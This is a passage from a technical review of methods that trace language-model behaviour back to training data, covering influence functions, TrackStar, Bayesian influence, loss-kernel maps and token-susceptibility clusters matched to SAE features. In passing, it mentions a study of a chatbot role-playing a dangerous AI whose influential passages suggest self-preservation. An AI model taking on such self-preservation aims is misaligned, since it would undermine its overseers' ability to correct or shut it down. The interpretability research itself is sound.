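For each pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues also correlated the two questions' influence scores across all 5 million documents. Questions that needed the same procedure with different numbers often had positively correlated scores, but most pairs of factual questions did not. To check whether similar wording explained this, they repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and the correlations mostly disappeared. Some of the remaining correlation seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

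The models may instead retrieve answers to reasoning questions from a few rare documents that were not in the random sample of 2.5 billion tokens. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for arithmetic on small numbers, and the correlations and the slope documents support their view.

Ruis and colleagues tested whether the scores predict what a model would do after different training, using fine-tuning data for the 7-billion-weight model. Removing the most influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random documents or documents picked by gradient similarity. This one success on fine-tuning data isn't enough to validate rankings of pretraining documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They blame errors in approximating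 the inverse Hessian and fine-tuning that may not have converged. They also argue that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour, a problem that better approximations would not fix.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

Keyword search can serve as a baseline as well as a way to choose candidates, because BM25 ranks passages without using the model. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) made the first quantitative comparison in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences and selected facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, a method had to find the sentences stating it among a few hundred distractors.

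The measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. A method scores 1 if the first correct sentence is always ranked first and 0.5 if it is always ranked second. BM25 scored 0.78, TracIn scored 0.62 at best, and a method that compares the model's activations on the two texts scored 0.64. The activation method did best with the output of the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into vectors, so it was probably detecting mostly shared words.

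Akyürek and colleagues then reduced the lexical overlap by inventing facts about entities with several spellings, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". TracIn now scored a perfect 1, the activation method 0.996 and BM25 0.88. Shared wording had evidently helped BM25 on the real facts. The invented facts also removed another problem, which the researchers call saturation, where gradients are small on facts that a model has nearly learned before fine-tuning.

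The small pool inflated the scores of the methods that use the model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran TRAK on a similar task. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distractors and 0.001 when searching 19.6 million sentences.

Their own method, TrackStar, can search an entire pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. TrackStar turns the loss gradient g of each passage, and of each query, into a shorter vector

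G = R^(−1/2) P (g / √V),

and the influence score is the cosine of the angle between the passage's vector and the query's. V holds the typical squared size of the gradient for each weight, which the optimiser already tracks during training, so dividing by √V stops a few outlying weights from dominating. As in TRAK, P is a random projection that shortens the gradient, here to 65,536 numbers, and R does the job of the Hessian. The researchers build R from a mixture of training gradients and query gradients, which plays down whatever the queries have in common. Without the mixture, many top passages merely imitated the template of the questions, such as "is located in the following country".

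They evaluated 5,415 facts with two measures. The first is the mean reciprocal rank of passages that another language model judged to state the fact. The second, which they call the tail-patch score, is the change in the probability of the correct answer after the finished model is trained for one more step on a retrieved passage, averaged over the top ten passages. The table also includes Gecko, a separate model that represents texts as vectors for search.

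| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 is about twice as good at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages change the model's prediction about two and a half times as much. Better keyword search wouldn't eliminate this difference in influence. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact gave a score of 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. The plain dot product does far worse than the cosine on this task because it fills the top of its ranking with long, irrelevant passages that have large gradients.

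The tail-patch score is also limited because it measures what a passage would teach the finished model, which may differ from what the passage taught the model when it first appeared in training. Chang and colleagues found that fewer of the top passages state the fact when it is extremely common, and they suggest saturation is part of the reason.

Many of the influential passages that don't state the fact contain part of it. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about an American professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed from the name. A passage saying that another man was born in Amsterdam supported the answer that his native language was Dutch. Other passages were noise, such as the notice for a gaming podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded. As models grew and trained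 on more text, more of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, but the two rankings still differed greatly even for the largest model.

### From a ranked list to a concept

The reader has to infer a concept from a ranked list of passages, and more than one concept often fits. The passages about the lonely computer and the man in the desert suggest a concept of self-preservation, but both also involve isolation, fear and an approaching end. A reader who had seen only the Alemayehu passage might conclude that the model had learned about Ethiopian deaths when it had learned something about Ethiopian names.

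Highly ranked documents may share a property, such as containing code, only because it is common in the training data. One way to check is to see how common the property is in the rest of the data. Ruis and colleagues did this for document sources and found that text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was ten times as common near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the pretraining data.

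A stronger check is to edit a passage and compute its influence again, as Grosse and colleagues did in their Zorald Pfaff example. If a page of dialogue ranks highly for a closing quotation mark, a researcher can test one version with only the quotation marks removed and another with only the conversation replaced. The edit that lowers the score more suggests which property mattered. This requires no retraining, but it assumes that influence functions are accurate for the edited text.

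The correlations between slope questions are better evidence of a concept than any single query's list, because the same documents were influential when the numbers changed, and the control questions made similar wording a less likely explanation. But the researchers decided in advance which questions belonged together, so their experiment would not have revealed a grouping they hadn't thought of.

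An absence from the list is harder to interpret. Grosse and colleagues found no passages about complex planning among the most influential for the chatbot's role-play as a dangerous AI, and concluded that imitation of stories and articles was the simpler explanation. They also pointed out that a planning ability could draw on so many examples that none would reach the top. An influence of 1 means that an extra copy of the passage multiplies the completion's probability by about 2.7. In their 52-billion-weight model, no passage had an influence above 1 on any of the eight queries they plotted, and influences above 0.1 were rare.

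### What the largest runs cost

Researchers have had to trade the size of the model against the amount of data, so the largest published runs hold different records.

| Study | Largest model, in weights | Data scored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | At least 10 million pretraining passages, about 5 billion tokens |
| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | 5 million pretraining documents, 2.5 billion tokens |
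| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | A whole pretraining corpus, 160 billion tokens |

Ruis and colleagues had to keep all their query gradients in memory during a single scan, which limited them to about 80 questions per model. A new question would have required another scan. TrackStar avoids this by storing a shortened gradient for every passage, which new queries can reuse. Producing the gradients still takes about as much computation as a full training pass over the corpus, and storing them took 87 terabytes.

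Reading that much data back then becomes a bottleneck. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) timed an earlier method that stores gradients and found that it spent 96% of its query time loading them. The LoRIF method stores each layer's shortened gradient as the product of two thin matrices, which takes up to 20 times less space. It was used on Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. As of late 2026, Apertus-70B is the largest model in a published run over a substantial dataset, but that dataset is not pretraining text.

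Attribution software can run on even larger models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods, including EK-FAC, on models with up to 110 billion weights using four graphics processors. This was a test of speed, and it used only 512 training sequences, which is far too few to learn where a behaviour came from.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) searches several trillion tokens of training data in real time for word-for-word matches with a model's output. It can do this because it computes no gradients, but it doesn't estimate how the matching text affected the model. A linear probe also takes far less compute than an influence scan, since it needs only the activations on a few thousand labelled texts.

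Checking influence scores by retraining takes additional compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models generalise grammar, reports that this check alone took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

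## Bayesian influence: grouping examples by how their losses move together

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) estimates influence without the inverse Hessian and per-passage gradients that standard influence functions require. A researcher makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the trained model, all of which still do fairly well on the training data, and records each copy's loss on every passage of interest. If the losses on two passages rise and fall together from copy to copy, the model relies on some of the same weights for both, and emphasizing one passage more in training should lower the loss on the other. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* adapts it to a single trained neural network.

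### Why influence equals a covariance

The method replaces the trained weights θ* with a probability distribution over the weights θ near them:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−R(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²).

Since R is the total training loss, weights with a lower loss are more probable. The other term makes weights far from θ* improbable, and γ, the localisation strength, sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The distribution is a Bayesian posterior whose prior is centred on the trained weights.

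Now give a training example z a little extra weight ε. This multiplies the density at each θ by exp(−εL), where L is short for the loss L(z, θ), and rescales it so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The expected value of an observable φ becomes

E_ε[φ] = E[φ e^(−εL)] / E[e^(−εL)],

where E without a subscript is an average over the original distribution. For small ε, e^(−εL) is about 1 − εL, so the ratio is about

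E[φ] − ε(E[φL] − E[φ]E[L]).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and L. The expected observable therefore changes, per unit of extra weight, by

BIF(z, φ) = −Cov(φ, L).

Extra weight on z makes the copies with a high loss on z less probable. If those copies also tend to have a high loss on the query, the expected loss on the query falls. As with the influence function, a helpful example has a negative score.

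*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) relates this identity to the fluctuation–dissipation theorem in physics, which uses the random fluctuations of an undisturbed system to predict how it will respond to a small push. The identity is exact and doesn't require an invertible Hessian, a model at a minimum or a large dataset. But it describes the distribution over weights, whereas retraining produces one set of weights by gradient descent. The BIF can predict the results of retraining only if ordinary training behaves enough like drawing weights from such a distribution, which researchers have to test by experiment.

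### Sampling the altered models

Researchers draw weights from the distribution using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise.

1. Start at the trained weights θ*.
2. Run the current model on all the training examples and queries of interest, and record the losses.
3. Pick a random batch of training examples, compute the average gradient ĝ of their losses, and update the weights: θ ← θ − (η/2)[nβĝ + γ(θ − θ*)] + √η ξ. Here η is the step size, n is the number of training examples, β is a constant called the inverse temperature, and ξ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
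4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds of times, then start again from θ* to produce another chain of samples.
5. For each example and query, calculate the covariance of their recorded losses across all the samples.

The term nβĝ pulls the weights towards a lower training loss, γ(θ − θ*) pulls them back towards the trained model, and the noise stops them from settling. Researchers tune nβ as a single number. Including β multiplies every score by the same constant, so β doesn't directly affect a ranking, but it changes how far the weights move.

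Step 3 needs gradients only for a small random batch. The passages of interest need only forward passes, in which the model computes its predictions. Each forward pass gives a separate loss for every token, so the same recordings provide the covariance between the loss on any token in one passage and the loss on any token in another. This per-token influence can show which part of a page mattered, which a single score for the whole page can't. Computing influence between every pair of tokens with EK-FAC would require a separate gradient for each token, which is impractical.

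### How it relates to the damped influence function

Suppose that θ* is a minimum of the training loss and that the distribution is narrow enough for the loss to look quadratic. Writing Δ for θ − θ*, the density is then proportional to exp(−½ Δᵀ(H + γI)Δ). This is a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix (H + γI)⁻¹. If the individual losses are also close to linear, the loss on z varies as g_zᵀΔ and the loss on the query as g_qᵀΔ, so

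BIF(z, q) ≈ −g_qᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹g_z.

This is the damped influence function, with localisation strength as the damping.

In the earlier example with two weights, the covariances match the scores from the inverse Hessian, apart from the minus sign. The loss had curvature 4 along one weight and 1 along the other, so with γ = 0 the weights have variances of 1/4 and 1. The losses on A, B and the query vary as 2Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₁ + Δ₂, so the covariance with the query is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. Setting γ to 5 shrinks the variances to 1/9 and 1/6 and the covariances to 0.22 and 0.17, so A now ranks above B.

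Elliott and Murfet explain that the flattest directions contribute most to the covariance because the weights move furthest along them. In a direction with no curvature, only γ limits how far the weights move, so its value matters a great deal.

The equivalence also shows that published comparisons of the BIF with EK-FAC can use very different amounts of damping. When the sampler multiplies the average loss by nβ, the corresponding damping on the average loss's Hessian is γ/(nβ). In one retraining experiment on images, γ was 10,000 and nβ was 200, which gives the BIF a damping of 50, while EK-FAC's damping was 10⁻⁸.

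When the losses aren't linear, the BIF also includes terms that the influence function leaves out. The first of these depends on the curvatures of the two individual losses. If the model predicts two tokens as well as it can, both gradients are zero and changing the weights can only raise the losses. A score based on gradients would then be zero, but the covariance of the losses is positive if the same changes raise both. It isn't clear how much this matters in practice.

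### Matching words and images

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* gives examples of per-token influence in the language model Pythia-2.8B. The loss on "She" moved with the loss on the French "elle", and the loss on "3" moved with the loss on "three". The loss on "objectives" moved with the losses on "goals", "motives" and the first part of "Maximizing". Shared spelling can't explain these matches. The examples illustrate the method but don't measure how often it succeeds.

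For these examples, the researchers varied only the model's attention weights. Grosse and colleagues held attention fixed, so the two sets of results describe different parts of a language model.

The researchers also used correlations here instead of covariances, which removes the effect of how much each token's loss varies. This could help with closing quotation marks that the model already predicts well, because their losses have small covariances but could still be highly correlated.

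Results for whole passages were harder to interpret. The researchers took a query from Grosse and colleagues, in which a chatbot describes its objective function, and scored 400 passages with both methods on Pythia-2.8B. Neither method's top three passages had an obvious connection to the query. The BIF's top three mostly shared common tokens with it, such as full stops, "for" and "to". With so few passages, there may have been no good match.

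The methods agreed more on images. The researchers compared them on Inception-v1, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. In three of the four examples they published, the BIF and EK-FAC ranked the same training image as the most influential.

The BIF and EK-FAC sometimes gave opposite results on whether an image helped or harmed. For a photograph of a lemon, the BIF scored pictures of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that both could be right at different levels of detail: oranges may help the model to recognise fruit but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. If this is correct, the sampler's settings partly determine whether the scores indicate a concept of fruit or a concept of lemons.

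### Accuracy and cost

Only two of the main comparisons with EK-FAC tested whether the scores predict what happens when researchers train again. The others measured running time.

| Experiment | What it measured | BIF compared with EK-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining a classifier on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | About equal |
| Fine-tuning Pythia-14M on Wikipedia | Accuracy | Score of 0.110, against 0.221 |
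| Timing on the CIFAR-10 classifier | Cost | About 5 times slower |
| Timing on the largest Pythia models tested | Cost | About 100 times faster |

The researchers trained 100 networks from scratch on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and calculated each method's linear datamodelling score. The BIF did slightly better than EK-FAC when the dataset was small and slightly worse when it was large, though the second difference was within the margin of error. Both did better than gradient dot products and TRAK, but TRAK was run on only one model instead of its usual ensemble.

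When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the scores for the BIF and EK-FAC rose and fell together but varied substantially. They concluded that either the linear datamodelling score is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples. Their version of the score ranks the test images for each retrained network, whereas Park and colleagues rank the retrained networks for each test image, so the numbers from the two studies aren't comparable.

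The BIF did much worse in its only accuracy test so far on a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 passages from Wikipedia. The BIF scored 0.110 with the best settings from a wide search. This was half of EK-FAC's score and also below the plain gradient dot product's 0.198. The researchers attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights and expect better samplers to close the gap.

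The BIF's hundredfold speed advantage comes from a test with 400 passages and 18 queries. EK-FAC spent most of that test fitting its approximation of the Hessian, which a researcher can reuse for later queries. The BIF needs no such preparation, but it requires a forward pass on every passage for every sample of the weights. With the timing test's 2,000 samples, scanning the 10 million passages that Grosse and colleagues scored would take 20 billion forward passes. EK-FAC needs only one gradient per passage, which takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes. The BIF is therefore better suited to comparing every token in a small collection than to searching a training corpus. Retraining at the scale of the timing test would have taken too much compute, so nobody knows whether the BIF's faster scores were as accurate as EK-FAC's.

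### Turning covariances into a map

So far, one example has been the cause and the other the query. Because covariance is symmetric, a researcher can also use one set of examples for both roles and compute the covariance for every pair. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, call the resulting table the loss kernel. Each row shows how one example relates to all the others, and examples that the model handles alike should form groups. The examples don't have to come from the training data, since the table describes how the model treats them, not where it learned to do so.

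To draw a map, the researchers convert each correlation R into a distance, 1 − R, and use a program called UMAP to place the examples on a page so that near neighbours stay close together.

They first tried this on a small transformer trained to do addition and division modulo 97. Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, and modular division is the inverse of modular multiplication. The map of 10,000 problems showed one cluster for addition and another for division. A small third cluster contained the problems that divide zero by another number, which always gives zero.

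This separation would be expected if the model used entirely separate weights for addition and division. The training loss would then be a sum of two parts, one for each set of weights, so the density would be a product and the two sets of weights would vary independently. The covariance between the losses on an addition problem and a division problem would therefore be zero. The measured covariances between the tasks were concentrated near zero, but the researchers didn't check whether the weights were separate. They also gave each task its own symbols, which makes separation easier because each symbol has its own weights at the input.

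Adam and colleagues used Inception-v1 to map 10,000 photographs outside its training data. Animals fell mostly on one side and objects on the other, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds and diapsids (the group that includes snakes) each had a region among the animals. Other neighbours shared a texture or shape. For example, a fur coat was close to fluffy animals.

To measure this, the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy and supplies ImageNet's class names. An image's 30 nearest neighbours shared a category with it more often than expected by chance, even after the researchers excluded neighbours from the same class. This is evidence that the groupings follow categories people recognise, although the method did not use the hierarchy.

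Some groups don't correspond to a concept. The researchers found that correlations between images with the same label are often spurious. The classifier's last layer has a set of weights for each label, and noise in those weights raises or lowers the loss on all the images with that label together. Ten sampling steps on an untrained network were enough to recover every image's label. The researchers therefore removed links between images with the same label before drawing the map.

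In a language model, the label is the token to be predicted. Leaving out pairs with the same token would remove this artefact, but it would also prevent us from comparing one plain closing quotation mark with another. The artefact alone wouldn't separate closing marks from opening ones, because both are the same token.

The map also depends on the localisation strength, γ. With γ at 100, an image's neighbours tended to share its colours, while at 1,300 they were much more likely to share its place in WordNet. Both are real similarities in how the model's losses respond, so there may be no single correct map. But a researcher who chose γ because the map matched WordNet couldn't count the match as independent evidence that the model had learned WordNet's categories.

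In another experiment, the groupings reflected how the model had learned the examples. The researchers gave 1,000 training images the wrong labels and trained Inception-v1 until it had memorised them. The mislabelled images formed their own cluster on the map, although they had no subject in common. Their losses varied on average about twice as much as those of normal images, presumably because a memorised answer depends on more precise weight settings.

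Adam and colleagues did not compare their map with one made from activations, and they call the relationship between the two an open question. They also note that researchers could build a similar table from ordinary influence functions, so mapping examples by influence doesn't require the BIF.

### How influence changes during training

The maps above describe finished models. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) computed the BIF at many checkpoints and found that the same example can improve a model's performance on a query at one stage of training and worsen it at another.

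The clearest case is a small network that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While the network is learning what animals have in common, the dog example helps it predict the sparrow's features. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, the dog example makes its predictions about the sparrow worse.

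The researchers checked this by retraining without the dog example and comparing the losses throughout training. The curves had a similar shape to the BIF's, though the match is somewhat overstated because they displayed the sampler settings that best fit the retraining results. But they also tried removing the dog example for just 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different times. Removing it harmed predictions about the cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped them most around epoch 6,000, close to when the BIF was lowest and highest.

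Their theory also predicts peaks in influence when a model switches from one solution to another. Suppose that the distribution over weights is split between two solutions, with a share π in one and 1 − π in the other. The covariance of the losses on examples i and j is then the average covariance within the solutions plus

π(1 − π) dᵢ dⱼ,

where dᵢ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example i, and dⱼ is the same for j. This extra term is largest when π is one half, and for the examples on which the solutions differ most. A sudden peak can therefore identify the examples that a model is learning to handle in a new way.

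In Pythia-14M, the losses on opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, moved together very early in training. They soon began to move in opposite directions as the model learned to tell opening delimiters from closing ones. As training continued, the losses on matching square, curly and angle brackets could come to move together, but those on parentheses did not. Averaging over a whole class of tokens can hide such differences.

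The researchers then tested whether the BIF could predict the best time to teach a pattern. They chose induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" in a text predicts B when it next sees A. They trained a transformer with 3 million weights several times, from the same starting weights and with the data in the same order. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a different window of 500 steps. Doing this early in training made the attention heads that perform induction form later or stopped them from forming properly. Doing it after about 4,000 steps, when the BIF between induction tokens was falling rapidly, made them form sooner.

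A ranking from the final checkpoint can therefore mislead readers about where a concept came from. Late in training, the dog example could look harmful to predictions about the sparrow, even though it had helped the network learn what animals have in common. Adding up scores over checkpoints, as TracIn does, can also hide this early help, because the later harm may cancel it out.

In the small network, influence also disappears once learning is complete, because the influence formula multiplies by the remaining error on the query. A probe could still find the distinction between animals and plants in the activations, but researchers would need the earlier checkpoints to trace it back to the data.

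## Clusters of token responses compared with sparse autoencoder features

Susceptibilities relate each token in context to the model's components, such as its attention heads, whereas the loss kernel compares examples with one another. Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, then looked for SAE features that matched the groups. This is the most direct published comparison between concepts found through influence and concepts found through activations.

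### How a head responds to a token

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced the method on a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. They sample altered copies of the trained model, as for the BIF, but use an observable tied to one head. For a head C, the observable φ_C is the rise in the model's average loss, L, when only the weights in C have changed. The susceptibility of C to the token y in context x is

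χ_C(x, y) = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L),

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. Before interpreting the sign, the researchers subtract the head's average over all tokens.

Suppose a head helps the model close quotations. Changes that damage the head raise both the average loss and the loss on closing quotation marks, so its susceptibility to those marks is negative. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". A positive value suggests "suppression", meaning that the head makes the token less likely. In their model, some heads had positive susceptibilities to repeated phrases such as "Prior Art", which suggests that those heads suppress repetition.

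Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities had very small correlations with how hard a token is to predict and with how much the loss on it changes when a head is deleted. They therefore seem to add information beyond these two measures. The same token could also have a positive susceptibility in one context and a negative one in another.

They then put the values in a table with a row for each token in context and a column for each head. They used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation, and they call this approach structural inference. One combination accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the heads in a layer mostly respond to a token together. The analysis still separated the heads that perform induction from those that predict common short phrases.

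### Why similar tokens should get similar responses

Gordon and colleagues argue that tokens which follow their contexts for similar reasons will have similar susceptibilities. They start by treating the data as a table of the probability of every possible next token after every possible context. Their simplest example has three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. One is always followed by a capitalised word, one is always followed by a new line, and the third is followed by either with equal probability.

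| Next token | Context that takes a capital | Context that takes a new line | Ambiguous context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New line | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a table into a sum of simpler ones, splits this table into two.

| Next token | Context that takes a capital | Context that takes a new line | Ambiguous context |
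| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalised word | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 |
| New line | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 |

Gordon and colleagues call these simpler patterns modes of the data distribution. The mode with 0.5 in every cell captures what the contexts share, which is that a sentence has just ended, so a capital or a new line should come next. The other mode captures the difference between continuing the paragraph and ending it. The ambiguous context has zeros in this mode because it gives no information about which will happen.

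Each token in context has a propensity for each mode, which measures how far that mode explains why the token follows. Covariance is linear, so the token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes:

χ(x, y) = Σₘ sₘ(x, y) χₘ − χ̄.

Here sₘ is the propensity for mode m, χₘ lists all the components' responses to that mode, and χ̄ is the same for every token. The full formula also has terms that combine the contexts of one mode with the tokens of another.

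Two tokens with similar propensities therefore get similar susceptibilities. The propensities depend only on the data, but χₘ depends on what the model has learned. If a model has not learned to tell where paragraphs end, its response to the contrast mode is close to zero, and tokens that differ only in that mode will have similar susceptibilities. If their susceptibilities differ, that is evidence that the model has learned the distinction.

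The argument doesn't work in reverse, because two unrelated patterns could happen to produce similar responses. Nobody can calculate the modes of real text, since this would require knowing the true probability of every token after every context. The claim that real clusters correspond to modes is therefore a hypothesis. Pythia-14M has clusters that fit the example. Several contain capitalised words after a full stop, such as "However" and "Therefore", and another consists mostly of new lines after a full stop.

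### From 780,000 tokens to 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models. The parts included computer code, patents, emails and maths problems. For each token, they computed 32 susceptibilities, one for each component of the model. The paper describes the components as attention heads, but Pythia-14M has only 24 of these. The other eight are presumably its six multilayer perceptron layers and the two sets of weights that turn tokens into vectors and back.

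As in the smaller model, the components mostly responded together, with one combination accounting for 71% of the variation. The researchers therefore put all the components on the same scale and subtracted each token's average response across them, which left the differences in how strongly the components responded to that token.

They then looked for clusters as follows.

1. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours stronger links.
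2. Pick a token at random and follow a random walk along the links, returning to the start with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them.
3. Cut the ranking at the point that gives the set with the lowest conductance. Conductance is roughly the total strength of the links leaving a set, divided by the total strength of all its members' links.
4. Discard the set if it contains more than 99% of the ranked tokens, which means that the walk began in the dense middle of the data. If the set has fewer than 20 tokens, discard the starting token. Otherwise, save the set as a cluster.
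5. Start again from a token not yet covered, until fewer than 0.1% remain.

This produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each, which together contain about 64% of the tokens. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 labeled each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They also chose 12 clusters, some at random and others as illustrations, and checked 30 random tokens from each. In seven of these clusters, more than 90% of the checked tokens fit the theme, and only one cluster had fewer than 75%.

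Many clusters separate uses of the same token.

| Token | Uses that fall into different clusters |
| --- | --- |
| Asterisk | Multiplication; italics in formatted text |
| Slash | Fractions; dates; web addresses |
| Opening bracket | Before a function's argument; before a multiple-choice option |
| Dollar sign | Start of a formula; end of a formula |
| 00 | Minutes in a time; a byte in hexadecimal code |

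Other clusters group different tokens that have the same use. One consists of the letters h, u, y, o and w as variable names after a multiplication sign. Others contain "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the names of months and seasons. One cluster contains closing quotation marks, including tokens that combine a closing mark with a comma or full stop, but excludes opening marks.

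The separation of closing quotation marks from opening ones seems to depend on the training loss. The researchers tested this by repeating the analysis with models altered by plain Gaussian noise, which changes the weights at random regardless of the loss. The two kinds of mark no longer formed separate clusters. The analysis also produced only 288 clusters, which were smaller and contained less varied tokens.

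Some clusters repeat the same pattern, so the number of clusters is not a count of distinct concepts. Two clusters contain "States" after "United", and three contain the opening bracket after a function's name in maths problems. One cluster is labelled "Not clear". Most of the patterns are very simple, and the researchers describe even their most abstract clusters as "still quite low-level".

### Matching the clusters to features

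No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used three that other researchers had trained on layers 2 to 4 of Pythia-70M. Together, the three SAEs have 98,304 features.

For each cluster, they ran Pythia-70M on up to 30 tokens, each with about 30 tokens of text on either side. They counted a feature as unusually active on a token if its activation was at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile of its activations in that stretch of text. They then ranked the features by their average activation on the cluster's tokens. A cluster had a match if one of the top-ranked features was unusually active on at least 80% of these tokens.

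By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. To check that the matching features were specific, the researchers measured how often each was unusually active on tokens from 20 other clusters. The rate was below 5% for almost all of the features. For example, the feature that matched the answers "True" and "False" in maths problems was unusually active on 90% of the tokens in that cluster and 0.2% of the tokens from the other clusters.

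This check doesn't show how many matches to expect by chance. Groups of tokens chosen at random would probably have few matches, since most features are inactive on most tokens. A better baseline would be groups formed without susceptibilities, such as all occurrences of "States" or of "the" after "that". If half of those groups also had matches, the 50.8% would show little about whether the two methods had found the same concepts. Gordon and colleagues report neither this baseline nor one using SAEs with random directions.

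The rule also compares two points in the model's computation. A token's susceptibilities concern how the model predicts the token from the preceding text, but the SAE features come from the token's own position, where the model has already received the token as input. A feature that only detects the word "States" could therefore match the cluster for "States" after "United", even if it had no role in predicting the word. The specificity check wouldn't reveal this, because most other clusters don't contain that word.

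In the full list of clusters, the researchers labelled some as bigrams, which are fixed phrases such as "United States" where the last word is nearly always the same. They listed 18 clusters as higher-level, mostly because these group different tokens that share a role.

| Clusters | Number | With a matching feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bigrams | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Higher-level patterns | 18 | 3 (17%) |
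| All | 510 | 259 (51%) |

Clusters therefore match SAE features best when recognising a single token is enough, and worst when they look most like concepts. The unmatched clusters include variable names in maths problems, prepositions, superlatives such as "most" and "best", and the modal verbs "will", "must", "should" and "would". An SAE may have separate features for "will" and "must", in which case neither could be active on 80% of a cluster that mixes them, even though together they would cover much of it.

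Other clusters seem to lack a match by accident. Two of the three clusters for the opening bracket after a function's name match the same SAE feature, while the third has no match, although its label is almost identical. Some matches could also be missing because the two models differ. Gordon and colleagues found 254 clusters in Pythia-70M itself, and comparing those with the SAEs would have removed this problem, but they don't report doing so.

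Some of the matches are doubtful too. One feature matches five clusters with no obvious connection:

- "Let" at the start of a maths problem
- the variable name v after "Let"
- a command for loading packages in LaTeX, a typesetting language
- part of a function name in computer code
- part of an address in emails from the company Enron.

This feature may respond to something about how text is formatted, but it can't stand for all five concepts in the labels. In other cases, it makes sense for clusters to share a feature. One feature matches four clusters for the word "and", and another matches four for "I". The SAE has one broad feature for each of these words, while the clustering makes finer distinctions.

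Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate. Each token belongs to at most one cluster but usually activates several SAE features, so a cluster may reflect one pattern in a token while the most active feature reflects another. They also checked only whether clusters have matching features, not what proportion of the SAEs' features have a matching cluster. At most 259 of the 98,304 features served as matches, and many of the others may respond to patterns too rare to form a cluster among 780,000 tokens. The comparison shows that the two methods often pick out the same simple token patterns, but it is much weaker evidence that they find the same concepts.

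### Larger models

Gordon and colleagues repeated the clustering on five larger Pythia models.

| Weights in the model | Clusters | Susceptibilities per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

The method found fewer clusters in the larger model, even though a larger model should have learned more patterns, and most of those clusters were already present in Pythia-14M. The researchers suggest three possible reasons. Sampling the weights of a larger model is harder, distances become noisier when each token has hundreds of susceptibilities, and a model that responds to more patterns may give each token a more mixed response. They propose applying dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to the susceptibilities, which would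 let a token belong to several patterns.

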